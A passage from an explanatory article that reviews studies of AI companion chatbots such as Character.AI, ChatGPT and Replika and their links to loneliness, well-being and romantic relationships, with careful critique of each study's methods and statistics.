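The evidence for the second half of the cycle is weaker and comes from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater chatbot use didn't predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn attributes this to social connection being a more stable trait, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change much. That may be right, but a result that appears on one measure and not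 another could also be partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

Repeated surveys also can't rule out other changes in people's lives as the cause of their loneliness. Suppose a man's closest friend starts a demanding job in May and gradually stops calling. In June the man begins talking to a chatbot in the evenings, and by October he rarely hears from his friend and is much lonelier. His chatbot use rose before his loneliness did, but he would have become lonely without the chatbot too.

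Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, house moves, new relationships and new children to test whether such events might explain the link between chatbot use and feeling less connected. According to Hedrih, people felt less connected after a break-up but didn't use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the link. Asking about specific events would miss gradual changes, such as a friend slowly drifting away.

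#### The second survey of Character.AI users

Most of the same Stanford team also surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for company a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had initially used them for company. Some people therefore seem to end up using chatbots for company without having sought it.

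The study's evidence on well-being is less conclusive than its subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, suggests. People's chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. Their later well-being was linked to their use in the second survey, which measured both at the same time. The model adjusts for well-being at the start, so initial unhappiness alone doesn't explain the link. But someone who became depressed during the year might have turned to Character.AI as a result.

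The researchers also conclude that less time with people in person "mainly explained" the link with lower well-being. Their own figures suggest that it explains less than a third. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 more well-being:

through time with people: −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

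remaining link: −0.06

total: −0.08

The total link is very small, and time with people accounts for about a quarter of it (0.02 / 0.08). The rest was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Users who see little of other people may stay at home because of Character.AI, or they may use it because illness keeps them at home. The results are consistent with displacement but are weak evidence for it.

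Another problem is that the study lost nearly two-thirds of its original sample. Most of those who left were no longer active on the recruitment site, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Intensive users and happier people were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment relies on assumptions about the people who left. The average fall in life satisfaction between the surveys, from 4.99 to 4.41, may also partly reflect who came back.

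### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest users

Companies have records of how people use chatbots, so they don't have to rely on people's memory or willingness to answer a survey. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, including seeking support, expressing affection for ChatGPT and signs of loneliness. The researchers didn't read the conversations themselves.

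The most detailed analysis covered about 6,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode heavily and mostly in English. Even in this group, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers, often doing so in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users for each classifier, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

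To see how concentrated this is, suppose that the top tenth show a particular cue in 20 per cent of their conversations and everyone else in 1 per cent. If all of them have the same number of conversations, the top tenth account for:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 69 per cent of the conversations with that cue

Emotional use is probably concentrated in an even smaller share of ChatGPT users as a whole, because heavy voice users aren't typical. In a separate sample, most of the cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

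Because of this concentration, the average effect in an experiment can hide a serious problem for a few users. If ChatGPT made one user in ten lonelier by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the others, the average effect would be only 0.05 standard deviations. A trial of ordinary users could easily miss an effect that small, and if it did find one, readers could mistake it for a trivial effect on everybody.

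Heavy use of companion apps may also be limited to a minority. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users in which only 15 per cent logged on every day and more than 90 per cent said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

Phang and colleagues also tracked their heavy users for up to three months. For most, emotional cues stayed about as common or became rarer, while a small group showed more. Attachment therefore did not usually deepen steadily over those few months.

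The logs contain no measure of well-being, so they can't show whether any of these people became lonelier. The researchers say they also knew too little about users' lives to tell whether some people's emotional use increased because of ChatGPT's behaviour or something outside it.

### What people write on Reddit

People who use Replika or have an AI partner often discuss it on Reddit, and many posted there before they had a companion. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", using everything they posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

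They then compared them with similar Reddit users who discussed ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, or who didn't discuss AI assistants at all. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among comparison users

This controls for lasting differences between the groups and for anything that affected both equally, such as a change in how people use Reddit. After joining a Replika forum, users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief. Their posts also contained more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

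The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika, which is doubtful here. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, and HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that they often turned to AI when they were lonely, grieving or going through the breakdown of a relationship. A widower who joins a Replika forum a month after his wife's death will probably write more about grief and loneliness that year even if Replika has no effect on him, while his matched counterpart may have suffered no such loss.

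Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 may also have affected the results. It came early in the period from which the researchers identified users, and many people wrote about losing the partner they knew. Such distress would be connected to the app but caused by losing a companion rather than having one.

Yuan and colleagues' study is better evidence than a one-time survey because it shows a change over time, but it can't separate the effect of Replika from the effect of whatever led people to try it.

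*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, gives a more favourable picture. Many writers reported that their lives had improved, most often because they felt less lonely, and few reported harm. Some acknowledged emotional dependence, and others grieved when an update changed their partner's personality. Many had started out using a chatbot for something practical.

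The study used the forum's top-ranked posts, so they reflect what its members liked to read. Someone who decided that an AI boyfriend had been a mistake would be less likely to post there, and such a post would be less likely to win approval. The study can help describe what these relationships are like, but it can't show how often they help or which of the three explanations is right.

An earlier study by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues had similarly mixed findings. They examined nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, written between 2017 and 2021, before companions used today's language models. Many users praised the app for making them feel less alone, but Laestadius told Scientific American that having one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries an "incredible risk of dependency".

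### Who seems to fare better or worse

People who use Character.AI mainly for entertainment, curiosity or practical help report higher well-being than those who use it for company. Those who want company and confide a great deal in the chatbots report the lowest well-being. Researchers looking for harm should therefore begin with this group, though many of them may have been unhappy before they started using Character.AI.

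Single Character.AI users were slightly less likely than those in relationships to use it mainly for company, and they used chatbots less intensively. The Wheatley Institute's survey also found more romantic AI use among people with a partner than among single people. Lacking close friends, unlike being single, seems to go with seeking company from Character.AI. Non-binary users were more likely than others to seek company there, and they reported lower well-being.

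The institute's later survey, *Secret Soulmates*, covered only young adults in relationships. It compared the 9 per cent who often both chatted and role-played with AI partners to the other respondents, adjusting for age, sex, education, sexual orientation and religious attendance.

| Estimated chance of reporting | Regular users of AI partners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A highly satisfying relationship | 57% | 49% |
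| A highly stable relationship | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication with their partner | 74% | 82% |

The greater satisfaction came only from physical intimacy. The researchers say regular use lowers the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46 per cent, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, and the probability was about a third lower.

Six in ten frequent users wished that their human partner behaved more like their AI companion. This result would follow from Rojas Estapé's argument if AI raises people's expectations of one another. But people with an inattentive partner also have more reason to want a change and to talk to an AI. The researchers write in one heading that AI partners "decrease the stability" of real relationships, but they acknowledge in the text that they can't tell whether the AI use or the instability came first.

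Results for men and women are hard to compare because surveys and forum studies reach different people. In the Wheatley Institute's first survey, young men were more likely than young women to have chatted with an AI partner. On Reddit's AI-partner forums, roughly 89 per cent of users are women, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The enthusiastic posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed may therefore be poor evidence about the men in the surveys.

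The biggest gap in the evidence concerns severely lonely people, who could benefit most from a companion and perhaps be harmed most. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but do not replace better food.
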